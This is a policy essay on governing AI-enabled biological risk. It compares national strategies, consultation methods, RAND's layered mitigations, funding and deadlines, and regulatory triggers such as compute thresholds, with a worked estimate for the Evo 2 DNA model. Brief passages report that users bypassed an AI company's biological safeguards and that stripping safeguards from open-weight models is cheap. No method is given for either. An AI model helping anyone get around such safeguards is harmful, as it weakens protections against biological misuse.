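| Policy organisations (17) | 94% | 94% | 82% |
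| All (130) | 76% | 74% | 47% |

Few people in industry worry about screening, while nearly everyone in policy organisations does, so an official who consulted only one group would hear mostly one view. Industry includes the DNA suppliers and the firms that sell screening tools. Its members know the systems best but also have the most to lose from criticism of them, and the study's results don't show how far each of these explains their lower concern. Officials should consult both groups and ask each for its evidence instead of averaging their opinions.

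One of the study's other statistics is wrong. Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues report that 91.8% of the 99 people who stressed the urgency of misuse also criticised current screening. That would be about 91 people, but only 61 criticised screening at all. According to their table, 56 people did both, which is 91.8% of the 61 critics but only 57% of those who stressed urgency. They appear to have swapped the two groups, which makes opinion look more united than it was.

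The study also has a possible conflict of interest. Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues favour functional screening, in which software estimates what a DNA sequence might do, and they cite a tool called Omnyra. Omnyra began as a student team at Stanford, according to Stanford H4D's *Meet H4D Team Omnyra*. Emilin Mathew, who co-wrote the interview study, lists Omnyra as an affiliation in *OmnyraCloud*, but the interview study declares no competing interests. A government can still use the interviews, but it shouldn't treat their support for functional screening as fully independent.

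### Small groups and wide ones

A small closed group can work quickly, which matters because AI changes fast. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. A year of public consultation would add to that delay. Small groups can also discuss dangerous details with less chance of a leak, and their members may speak more frankly.

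However, a small group doesn't know what it has missed. In the 130 interviews, people raised problems that a few specialists might well have overlooked. For example, cloud laboratories, which run experiments remotely for customers, often fall outside the framework that DNA suppliers have agreed among themselves. Academics worried about checks that would flag plainly legitimate orders, such as one from an authorised Ebola researcher. AI companies can miss such problems too. According to the Post, researchers complained that the biological restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and the company loosened them in August 2026.

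Wide consultation also makes it more likely that people will comply. DNA suppliers that choose not to screen orders said in interviews that cost, technical limits and complexity put them off. A government that knows this can offer money or free tools, which may work better than just demanding that they screen. People are also more likely to accept a rule as legitimate if they had a say in it, which matters when trust is low. Participants at Livermore thought Americans' trust in public health was eroding faster than before, and a government may one day need that trust to get people to stay at home or take a vaccine.

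In a wide consultation, well-funded groups can send more people and longer submissions, and a text that has to please everyone may end up vague. Inviting more people doesn't remove these problems unless somebody weighs what each participant has at stake.

Wide consultation seems the better default, with closed groups as an exception that officials have to justify. The concern about revealing dangerous information applies to only a small part of a national strategy. Officials can discuss which ministry leads, who pays for wastewater testing or how quickly a hospital must report an unusual case without helping an attacker. If they close the whole process to protect a few technical details, they lose useful advice on everything else.

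The usual way to combine the two is tiered access, such as the protected channels for sensitive details that experts proposed at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable. The Paraphrase Project shows how this can work and why it takes effort. The journal *Science* rejected the team's first paper because it described the work too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. The Tech reports that Eric Horvitz, who led the project, then endowed a non-profit group, where qualified researchers can now apply for material that the public cannot see. This arrangement gave the journal a paper that other scientists could check without requiring the team to publish everything.

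An official drafting a national strategy could start by publishing the questions and the non-sensitive evidence and inviting anyone to respond. A small vetted group would then examine the dangerous details. The group should include people from public health and DNA suppliers as well as security, or it will miss the same things a closed process does. The official would then publish the group's conclusions, with enough reasoning for outsiders to challenge them, and explain which comments changed the strategy.

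Dividing the vetted group by stage would reduce how much each member has to know. For example, someone who advises on checking DNA customers doesn't need to see the results of tests on an AI model. The August 2026 workshop had separate discussions on AI models and biological design, on synthesis and access, on real-world threats, and on governance across all of them.

The weakness of tiered access is that whoever controls it can favour familiar institutions. Checks designed around American or European universities could also shut out qualified researchers from poorer countries. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a public count of refusals would make unfair exclusion easier to spot. The official should also record whom they invited, who declined and why, so that others can later tell who was left out and who chose not to take part.

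### Scoring a real strategy

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for comparing what national AI policies provide on paper. Scorers collect a government's official documents up to a fixed date, rate each criterion on an ordered scale, and tie every score to the provision that supports it. An official can use the same approach to check how a strategy deals with the people it affects. The criteria are whether the government names the groups it needs (identification), gives them a way to be heard (engagement), and assigns them tasks (roles).

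The example is the biosecurity section of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The scale is a simple illustration, not Prabhakar and colleagues' own. A score of 0 means the plan's section covers no relevant group, 1 means it covers one group outside government, 2 means it covers several groups but leaves clear gaps, and 3 means it covers all the fields in the table at the start of this section.

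| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 2 | The White House names DNA suppliers, research institutions, national-security agencies and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. It leaves out public-health bodies, makers of biological AI tools and the communities that would bear an outbreak. |
| Engagement | 1 | The White House science office is to convene government and industry so that DNA suppliers can share data on suspicious customers. Nobody else outside government gets a comparable forum. |
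| Roles | 2 | The science office leads the work on data sharing, and CAISI develops evaluations with security agencies and research institutions. No agency has the job of enforcing the rule that federally funded institutions buy only from suppliers that screen. |

The engagement score is open to dispute because the White House asked for public comments before it wrote the plan and received more than 10,000. A scorer who counts that request as part of the government's policy could reasonably give a 2. This is why Prabhakar and colleagues assess a portfolio of documents instead of one prominent strategy, and record which documents they included.

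The plan's score for roles may be too high, because the plan gives the lead on data sharing to a White House office, and former officials say the White House at times had nobody working solely on biosecurity. Prabhakar and colleagues deliberately judge only what is on paper, so an official who uses their method should also find out who currently holds each post.

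## Writing the national strategy

An official who has a threat assessment and some advice can start drafting. The main choices are whether to write one strategy or several, which body leads, which measures to include, who pays for them, and when they are due. The American record is especially useful for comparison because the White House has issued six relevant documents since 2022, under two presidents, and anyone can see what happened to the earlier ones.

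### One strategy or several

The Biden White House's 2022 National Biodefense Strategy covers natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats in one document. Its five goals range from pandemics and biological weapons to farm biosecurity and laboratory safety, and involve fifteen federal agencies, according to *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026). Treating all three kinds of outbreak together makes sense as long as the same tests, vaccines and hospital beds work against all of them.

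Nabi, a physician who also writes on national security, thinks AI has undermined this reasoning. He argues that disease monitoring looks for variants of known pathogens and would miss something designed on a computer, and that stockpiled medicines may fail against an agent designed to resist them. A deliberate attack also requires forensic work to establish who did it, which a natural outbreak doesn't. He wants the government to treat the two as separate problems and give the deliberate threat clearer leadership and more money.

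His point about attribution is good. His other arguments depend on designed pathogens that nobody has publicly shown to work, and a person infected with one would still go to a hospital. Doctors probably wouldn't know in the first weeks whether an outbreak was natural, so a country with two strategies would have to choose between them when it knew least about the outbreak. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues avoid this by giving attribution its own chapter in a single framework, alongside prevention, detection, response and resilience.

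Britain also has a single strategy, the Biological Security Strategy, which the government published in June 2023 to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. Its four headings are understand, prevent, detect and respond. In a review included in Homeland Security News Wire's round-up *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, Christopher East of the Council on Strategic Risks reads the strategy as deterrence by denial, which means discouraging attackers by making an attack unlikely to succeed. AI appears in the strategy mainly as one of the technologies that change the risk. The government set up a separate body later in 2023 to test AI models.

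China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, covers epidemics, biotechnology research, laboratories, genetic resources, bioterrorism and biological weapons, but does not mention AI. China addresses AI separately in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator. It lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons among the risks of AI, and advises developers to keep sensitive data from such fields out of their training sets. The framework is guidance, so ignoring this advice is not in itself illegal.

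India and Singapore each spread their policy on AI and biology over several documents, so readers have to piece together what either government intends for AI-designed biology. India has had rules on genetically engineered organisms since 1989 and a law against weapons of mass destruction since 2005. Its *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary commitments, while its BioE3 policy of 2024 promotes AI in biology as an industry. Singapore controls dangerous agents through the Biological Agents and Toxins Act of 2005 and sets out its AI plans in the National AI Strategy 2.0 of 2023.

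The United States has also kept AI apart from its biodefence strategy, and this made the AI measures easier to undo. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, with a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. But the rule that federally funded researchers must buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders survived. According to *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, an analysis for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the rule began in Biden's order, and Trump renewed it in an order of May 2025 and again in the AI Action Plan that July.

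The rule on DNA orders probably lasted because it is a condition of research grants, which every administration awards, and because it places no requirements on AI companies. For most countries, Britain's single strategy for biological threats looks like the better model. Such a strategy needs a proper chapter on AI, though, and the AI strategy needs matching duties, so that the officials who deal with AI companies know what biosecurity officials expect of them.

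### Which body leads

Nabi writes that in the United States the health department leads on pandemics, the defence department on weapons, and the agriculture department on crops and livestock, but nobody coordinates their work. White House staff did much of the coordination until their team shrank in 2025.

The US research policy of July 2026 creates two new bodies. One is an independent board that will review research for all federal agencies, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biological societies. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the other is a group of agencies that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) will convene to monitor advances where AI and biology meet. The group is only required to monitor these advances.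 That is useful if someone has decided in advance what finding would lead to a new rule, but the White House has not announced any such trigger.

In Britain, the Cabinet Office and a lead minister who answers to Parliament are responsible for the strategy, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the other departments. The government also promised a leadership council with members from industry and universities. In China, the central national security leadership decides biosecurity policy, and a coordination mechanism brings in the health, agriculture, science and foreign ministries and the military. Chinese law also requires an expert committee to advise on strategy. This gives Chinese experts a firmer legal role than American experts have, but the role is only advisory and the government chooses the experts.

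In India, the electronics ministry leads on AI. The Department of Biotechnology promotes the biotechnology industry and hosts the committee that reviews genetic-engineering research, so it has to restrain an industry it wants to grow. In Singapore, the health ministry has been responsible for the law on dangerous biological agents, while the digital ministry handles AI policy. Coordination is probably easier in a small government, but someone still has to be responsible for it.

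Nabi would divide the American work between two existing bodies. The defence research agency DARPA would examine biological design tools before release, and an office of the Department of Homeland Security would enforce DNA screening. The plan's advantage is that it makes a specific body responsible for each task without creating a new agency, but DARPA funds research and has little experience of regulating. Officials elsewhere who copy the idea should look for a body that already inspects or licenses, then add AI expertise, because a government can probably hire specialists sooner than it can pass a law giving an office new powers.

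### Which measures to include

In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to end federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research and to replace the existing oversight policy. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026. Cobb explains that the old rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones depend on what the research could lead to. Research falls under the ban if it could seriously harm society and is meant to cause, causes or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or a vaccine less effective.

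CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* points out that a fixed list is no use against novel organisms once they become easy to design, although CSIS thinks this is considerably beyond today's best AI systems. A test based on consequences can cover unlisted agents, but it is vaguer, and researchers are the first who have to interpret it. They and their institutions must identify work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes, assess its risks and benefits, and plan how to reduce the risks before it goes to further review. They must also attest that other proposals fall outside the definition.

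The policy's other restricted category is international research. It bans covered work with foreign "entities of concern" and limits collaboration in countries whose safety oversight falls short of American standards. The head of the US funding agency decides which countries fall short. A laboratory in a poorer country could therefore lose an American partner because of its government's weak oversight, and neither the laboratory nor its government has a vote in the decision. If the aim is safer research, the strategy should state how a country can qualify and ideally offer help in doing so.

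For AI, the White House distinguished between designing something and making it, so its policy mostly exempts purely computational work. This protects a lot of harmless research, but it also lets someone publish a design tool before any of the policy's reviews apply.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the opposite emphasis, because the White House wrote it mainly to speed up AI development. Besides its biosecurity section, it includes proposals to set quality standards for biological data used in training, build secure computing for restricted federal data, and explore sequencing the genomes of life on federal land. Hopkins welcomes much of this, though her centre had recommended several of the provisions. Her main reservation is that the push for more data could produce datasets that increase pandemic risk, such as those on how viruses spread or avoid immunity. She wants access to such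 data to be controlled, and any sequencing programme to consider leaving out potential pandemic pathogens. She also asks agencies to hire people who know both AI and biology, since the plan covers only the recruitment of AI researchers.

China's law restricts who may do biotechnology research. It sorts the research into high, medium and low risk, and only legally established organisations in China may do high- or medium-risk work, with approval or registration. Individuals may not buy or own equipment on a control list. For people who take no federal money, these restrictions are stricter than anything in the American documents. They could stop careless amateurs as well as malicious ones, but they would also shut down community laboratories that do useful work. Outsiders have little independent evidence of how consistently officials enforce them.

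### Nine mitigations as a menu

An official who doesn't want to start from another country's law can start from the nine mitigations in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published in August (RAND, 2026). The mitigations are meant to work together. The report examines what different kinds of actor could do at each step before an attack, and where a safeguard could slow them down. It concentrates on catastrophes at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Ten times the confirmed COVID-19 death toll is about 70 million. Steph Guerra, the lead author, compares this on RAND's podcast with the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. A country that worries more about a small attack or a laboratory accident may want a different mix of mitigations.

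The table groups the nine measures by how they work. RAND finds that several of them are less effective if the United States acts alone. The last column gives an estimate of which ones, based on how each measure works.

| Mitigations | Whom they mainly stop | If one country acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three that restrict dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals with few resources or little expertise | Weak. People everywhere can download a model or dataset published abroad. |
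| One that expands checks on customers and products for materials that could go into a weapon | Individuals and poorly supplied groups | Partial. It reaches only suppliers under that country's control. |
| Two that detect misuse: real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, and sharing of warning signs | Better-resourced groups that can get past access controls but still leave traces | Partial for monitoring, weak for sharing. Signs held by foreign companies are missing. |
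| Three that deter: early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | States and well-funded groups | Fairly strong for response. Early warning and attribution need information from abroad. |

RAND wants all of these layers because the actors differ. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow a state with a weapons programme. A state has its own scientists and suppliers, so the remaining option is to convince its leaders that an attack would fail or that others would trace it to them. Participants in the Livermore workshop reasoned similarly, according to CGSR (2026), the research centre that held it. They expected an attacker to act in secret, which makes prompt detection and attribution central to deterrence. They thought the necessary technologies were now largely available but that the United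 States had not yet combined them into one system.

Deterrence also has limits. An attacker who expects to die may not care about being identified, and a false attribution could start a conflict. Rapid response is less open to these objections because it saves lives regardless of who is responsible or whether anyone was deterred.

Sharing warning signs may be the hardest of the nine measures to set up. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security News Wire's reprint of RAND's summary, explains that a person who approaches several AI developers and suppliers may look harmless to each of them, and the pattern appears only when somebody combines their records. No company can do that alone, so RAND wants central infrastructure, which would hold sensitive records about thousands of legitimate scientists. A strategy that includes this measure has to name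 who runs the database, who may search it and how people wrongly flagged can clear their names.

A small country without AI companies can't follow the menu in RAND's order. It could start with early warning and outbreak response, because it can run these itself and they also help against natural disease. It could then cover its own laboratories and suppliers, and join other countries' arrangements for the rest. It would depend on foreign governments and companies for safeguards on AI models, so it has good reason to ask for a say in them.

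RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026) discloses that RAND chose the topic itself and paid for the research from its investment fund and unrestricted gifts. Some of the money came from Longview and from a fund that Coefficient Giving advises, both of which support work on catastrophic risks. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. An official may still want to weigh the largest disasters, which RAND emphasizes, against the smaller ones that a health ministry deals with more often.

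### Money

According to Nabi, the United States spent about $20 billion on pandemic preparedness in the 2024 fiscal year. When he wrote in February 2026, CAISI, the AI testing centre, faced a proposed budget cut of 35%. He supports a call from Johns Hopkins experts for at least $8 million to $10 million a year for the government's AI safety work, including CAISI. Cost can hardly be the obstacle, since $10 million is only 0.05% of what the country spent on pandemic preparedness.

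He argues less convincingly from the same budget that pandemic work crowds out defence against deliberate attack. He says the $735 million for a public-health emergency programme is less than 3% of pandemic spending, but by his own figures it is nearly 4%. The money also pays for health departments to handle emergencies, and they would need it whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. He more usefully observes that the AI Action Plan directed officials to test advanced models for biological dangers without providing funding, testing protocols or a way to enforce the results.

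The British government said that about £1.5 billion a year supported its 2023 strategy, though much of this was probably existing spending on health and laboratories. The £100 million of public money for the AI Biosecurity Lab came three years later. China's law requires governments at county level and above to budget for biosecurity, but does not specify an amount.

India approved about 10,372 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion) over five years for its national AI programme, largely for computing power, start-ups and skills. Singapore promised more than S$1 billion for AI over five years. Neither figure is a biosecurity budget, so neither belongs in a comparison of countries' biosecurity spending. If India set aside even 1% of its programme for biological safety, it would have more than $10 million over the five years, about what the Johns Hopkins experts asked the United States to spend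 each year.

### Deadlines

The United States missed its deadlines. Its new policy on DNA screening was due on 1 August 2025, according to Hopkins, and came out fifteen months late. Its research policy was published almost fifteen months after the order.

In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health paused research it had flagged as potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. The new policy came out more than a year later, but the pause stayed in force until agencies finished their own guidance. Some of those projects may deserve to stop for good, but the researchers had to wait for an answer either way. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 26 October 2026, to set up the review board and 120 days, until 25 November, to publish guidance. An official who plans to halt work during a review should write down what happens if the review runs late, for example that an interim panel takes over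 the cases.

The 2022 biodefence strategy aims for vaccines within 100 days of an outbreak and repurposed medicines within 90. These targets are valuable because anyone can later check whether they were met, but they apply only after an outbreak has begun. Nabi also objects that they assume nobody has engineered the pathogen to resist medicines. Prevention targets are harder to write, but one could cover the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen, or the number of days between a new AI model's release and the government's own test of it.

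No new US biodefence strategy seems to have replaced the 2022 one. The Congressional Research Service mentions none in its briefing of 16 November 2026, and the Atlantic Council was still urging the White House in September to update its national strategies. Congress could write parts of the policy into law. One Senate bill, S. 4363, would require the next biodefence threat assessment to cover engineering biology and the modernisation of biosecurity rules. If the bill isn't enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

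Britain's target year of 2030 and its published progress report at least let outsiders hold the government to account. But AI changes too quickly for a fixed date to be enough. RAND warns that some of its mitigations will take years to build, so work on those has to start early. An annual review, plus another after a defined event such as a trial showing that AI greatly helps novices, would fit the evidence better than a review every five years.

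### Rules that are too weak or too heavy

People who fear weak rules can point to RAND's recent tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Guerra says these models were quite comparable in capability to the leading ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) goes further, claiming that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. Guerra is more careful, calling getting information from a model one small step on a long path, which fits the results of the laboratory trial with novices.

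The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are among those asking for stricter rules. Both signed the open letter to Congress on DNA orders, which warns that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may erode. But the duties in the letter would fall on DNA suppliers, so the signatures show less about how much regulation the two men would accept for their own companies.

Others fear that restrictions would hold back medicine. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists faster drug discovery, better mRNA design and improved cell therapies among the benefits of AI in biology, but rates the security risk as equally severe. Much of this work draws on data that biologists have always shared freely. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) raises the objection that restricting access to some of it could slow science. That harm would be hard to measure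 because nobody can count the medicines that researchers failed to find.

A case from September 2026 supports both sides. Anthropic reported that some people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including blocks on users in certain regions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company described them as "working scientists" and did not claim they intended harm. The safeguards were therefore unreliable, and they also hindered apparently legitimate work. Tightening them without other changes would make them harder to bypass but would hinder more of this work.

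Strict rules could help a country compete with China, although the usual worry is that they will make it fall behind. Hopkins cites a finding by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology that China exploits public data from abroad while closing off its own. If so, complete openness also helps a competitor. Nabi thinks a good screening system would give the United States an advantage over what he calls China's less regulated approach, but this description is hard to reconcile with a Chinese law that bars individuals from higher-risk research. Hopkins adds that an accident or attack could make the public lose trust in AI companies, and a country where this happens may end up with much heavier rules than the ones it avoided.

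As a compromise, Guerra proposes managed access, which applies tiered access to the small part of the data most open to misuse. Similar systems already work elsewhere. Researchers apply for access to some human genome data because of privacy, and GISAID, an international database of influenza sequences, checks who its users are. Pharmaceutical companies keep much of their data private anyway, so managed access would mainly affect universities and public institutes.

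Managed access seems the right default, because restricting a few datasets would probably do modest harm, while the harm from releasing the wrong one would be permanent. But a six-month wait for approval may end a doctoral student's project, even if it hardly affects a company with its own data. A strategy should therefore define the restricted data narrowly and set a time limit for decisions, in addition to providing the published criteria and right of appeal that any tiered system needs.

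### Five countries compared

The table compares the main documents in each country. A "yes" in the third column doesn't necessarily mean the country is safer, because a binding law can be poorly enforced and a voluntary plan can be well funded.

| Country | Lead body | Binding? | AI named? | Funding | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OSTP coordinates AI monitoring and research policy. Health, defence and agriculture departments lead in their own fields. | The 2022 strategy and the Action Plan, no. The 2026 research policy binds recipients of federal money. | Yes, in the Action Plan and the 2026 policy | About $20 billion for pandemic preparedness in 2024. No money attached to the Action Plan's biological tests. | No new biodefence strategy by November 2026. Agencies report yearly on the research policy. |
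| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office, with a lead minister | No | Yes, as a technology that changes the risk | About £1.5 billion a year | Target year 2030, with progress reports |
| China | Central national security leadership, with a coordination mechanism | The Biosecurity Law, yes. The AI framework, no. | Not in the law. The AI framework names biological weapons. | Governments must budget for biosecurity. No sum given. | None fixed |
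| India | Department of Biotechnology for genetic-engineering research, electronics ministry for AI | Biosafety rules and the weapons law, yes. AI guidelines, no. | In the BioE3 policy, as an opportunity | About 10,372 crore rupees over five years for AI. No comparable biosecurity figure. | None fixed |
| Singapore | Health ministry for dangerous agents, digital ministry for AI | The 2005 Act, yes. The AI strategy, no. | Not in the Act | More than S$1 billion over five years for AI. No comparable biosecurity figure. | None fixed in the Act. The AI strategy looks three to five years ahead from 2023. |

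## Setting rules for AI models

Few of the documents in the table place binding duties on AI model developers. A government that wants to add such duties must decide which models to cover and what to require of their developers. It can't examine every model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than 200,000 that generate text. Laws therefore use a trigger, a measurable property that brings a model or its developer under the rules.

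### Choosing a trigger

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most common trigger for rules. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and officials can apply it without judging anything about biology. It also predicts the capability of chatbots fairly well. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes whether it does so for biological AI tools as an open question. One reason for doubt is that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on good data than on compute, according to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models by the research organisation Epoch AI. A small model trained on sensitive data could therefore be more dangerous than a large one trained on harmless data.

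A capability trigger uses test results, so it comes closest to measuring what a government wants to know. But a model can't be tested until it has been built, and the result is only as good as the test. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can pass some tests on biological sequences by picking up simple features such as length, without any real biological skill. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because such tests reveal only a limited amount. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards. A legislature could likewise require precautions whenever tests leave serious doubt, though some harmless models would then face unnecessary restrictions.

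A trigger based on training data suits biological tools better. It could cover every model trained mainly on biological sequences, or only those trained on sensitive data, such as data on how viruses avoid immunity. The broad version would affect far more people, including those who build models for breeding wheat. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 used the influenza and coronavirus sequences in GISAID, while 159 used the Protein Data Bank, a general collection of protein structures. However, the narrow version requires somebody to write and update the list of sensitive data.

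Legislators use revenue thresholds to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a developer's revenue doesn't measure how dangerous its models are. In biology, a revenue threshold would exempt nearly all developers, because universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented models. Corporations developed a larger share of the 72 models that Epoch AI classes as notable, so a threshold would cover some of the important tools, provided they also met any other conditions in the law.

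A law's reach depends on both which triggers it uses and how it combines them. California applies its heaviest duties only to developers who pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, which covers fewer developers than either threshold would alone. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, covered models that passed either a high compute threshold or a much lower one for models trained on biological data, so it included biological models that the higher threshold would have missed.

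### Evo 2 and the thresholds

How rules treat Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, depends heavily on which threshold applies. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is one unit of training data, which for Evo 2 is a single letter of DNA. Epoch AI reports that the model has 40 billion parameters, and Chan and colleagues put its training data at about nine trillion letters.

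6 × (40 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (9 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The often-quoted figure of 9.3 trillion letters for Evo 2 gives the same answer after rounding. The rule is approximate, especially for a model whose design differs from a chatbot's, but the true training compute would have to be more than four times the estimate to reach the threshold for the EU's strictest duties.

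| Threshold | Operations | Evo 2's estimated compute | Does it cover Evo 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked US order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10<sup>23</sup> | About 22 times the threshold | It would have |
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup> | About 22 times the threshold | Probably not, because Evo 2 generates DNA and not language, images or video |
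| EU presumption of "systemic risk" | 10<sup>25</sup> | About 22% of the threshold | No |
| California's definition of a frontier model | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 2% of the threshold | No |

The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the US revoked its order, so the one rule that clearly fitted such a model never applied to it. The revocation may have made little practical difference in this case, because the order would only have required reports and the makers of Evo 2 had already filtered its training data. It matters more for the next developer, who may be less careful.

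Restoring the old threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations would not be enough either. The biological models whose compute Epoch AI could find or estimate ranged from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Many small tools would fall below the threshold, whatever data they used.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced. Only the heavier duties have much to do with biology, as the light ones cover matters such as summarising the training data and respecting copyright. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk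 if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that such a model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the details on biology. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four kinds of risk, one of which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

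For biology, a signatory must write scenarios of how its model could contribute to harm, gather evidence from tests and other sources, and estimate the risk. It then compares the estimate with criteria it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must do all this before putting the model on the market and keep monitoring afterwards. It must also forecast when it will build a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, review its rules at least once a year, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming them.

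The main weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable biological risk. The AI Office can question a company's reasons, but there is no limit that every model must meet. However, all signatories use the same definition of the risk, which one company's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) repeats. The definition covers AI help that leads to accidents as well as attacks, so it includes risks from well-meaning amateurs as well as terrorists.

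The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Most biological tools fall outside these rules. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that models with one defined task, such as forecasting the weather, probably don't count as general-purpose. The same reasoning would exclude a model that only predicts protein shapes. The Commission can't bring such a model under the rules by designating it, because it can designate only general-purpose models. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, which include many biological tools.

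People who adapt an existing model are usually exempt too, because they take on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey started from someone else's model. The rule makes sense for a company that adjusts a chatbot to answer customers' questions, but in biology a little extra training on sensitive data could matter more than a lot of training on ordinary data.

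The code covers biological tools indirectly, because signatories accept that they should consider other software that people may foreseeably combine with their model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that AI agents can already choose and run several biological tools in initial tests. A company whose agent can do this should therefore include such tools in its assessment, even though the tools' developers have no duties of their own.

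### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used for later adjustments. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release a new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

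The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people, would not have met the casualty threshold. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere. This seems reasonable for a single fact, but a developer could argue that the exclusion also covers help with finding the right source, which the computer-based study of novices suggested is much of AI's value.

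California's law mainly provides published commitments that the state can then enforce. It doesn't require a model to pass any biological test, and officials can't use it to block a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company that earns more than $500 million a year. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the law isn't specific to biosecurity and doesn't directly address protein-design models.

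New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a law on frontier models, so one company may have to comply with several state laws. A university laboratory with a powerful DNA model falls outside both California's and New York's laws for the same reasons, so New York's law does not close the gap that California's leaves on biological risk.

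### The gap for biological tools

In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe biological tools as narrow but highly capable. Because the tools are narrow, they fall outside rules for general-purpose models, even though being narrow doesn't make them safe.

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (Webster et al., 2025) is the best evidence on how many such tools need attention. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience produced the index and counted 1,107 tools in 76 countries. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of 1,131. In both versions, the researchers assessed the same 57 advanced tools in detail, scoring each on what it could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was.

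RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", or of high concern. Another 15 were "Amber", which calls for case-by-case review. The remaining 29, about half, needed no immediate action.

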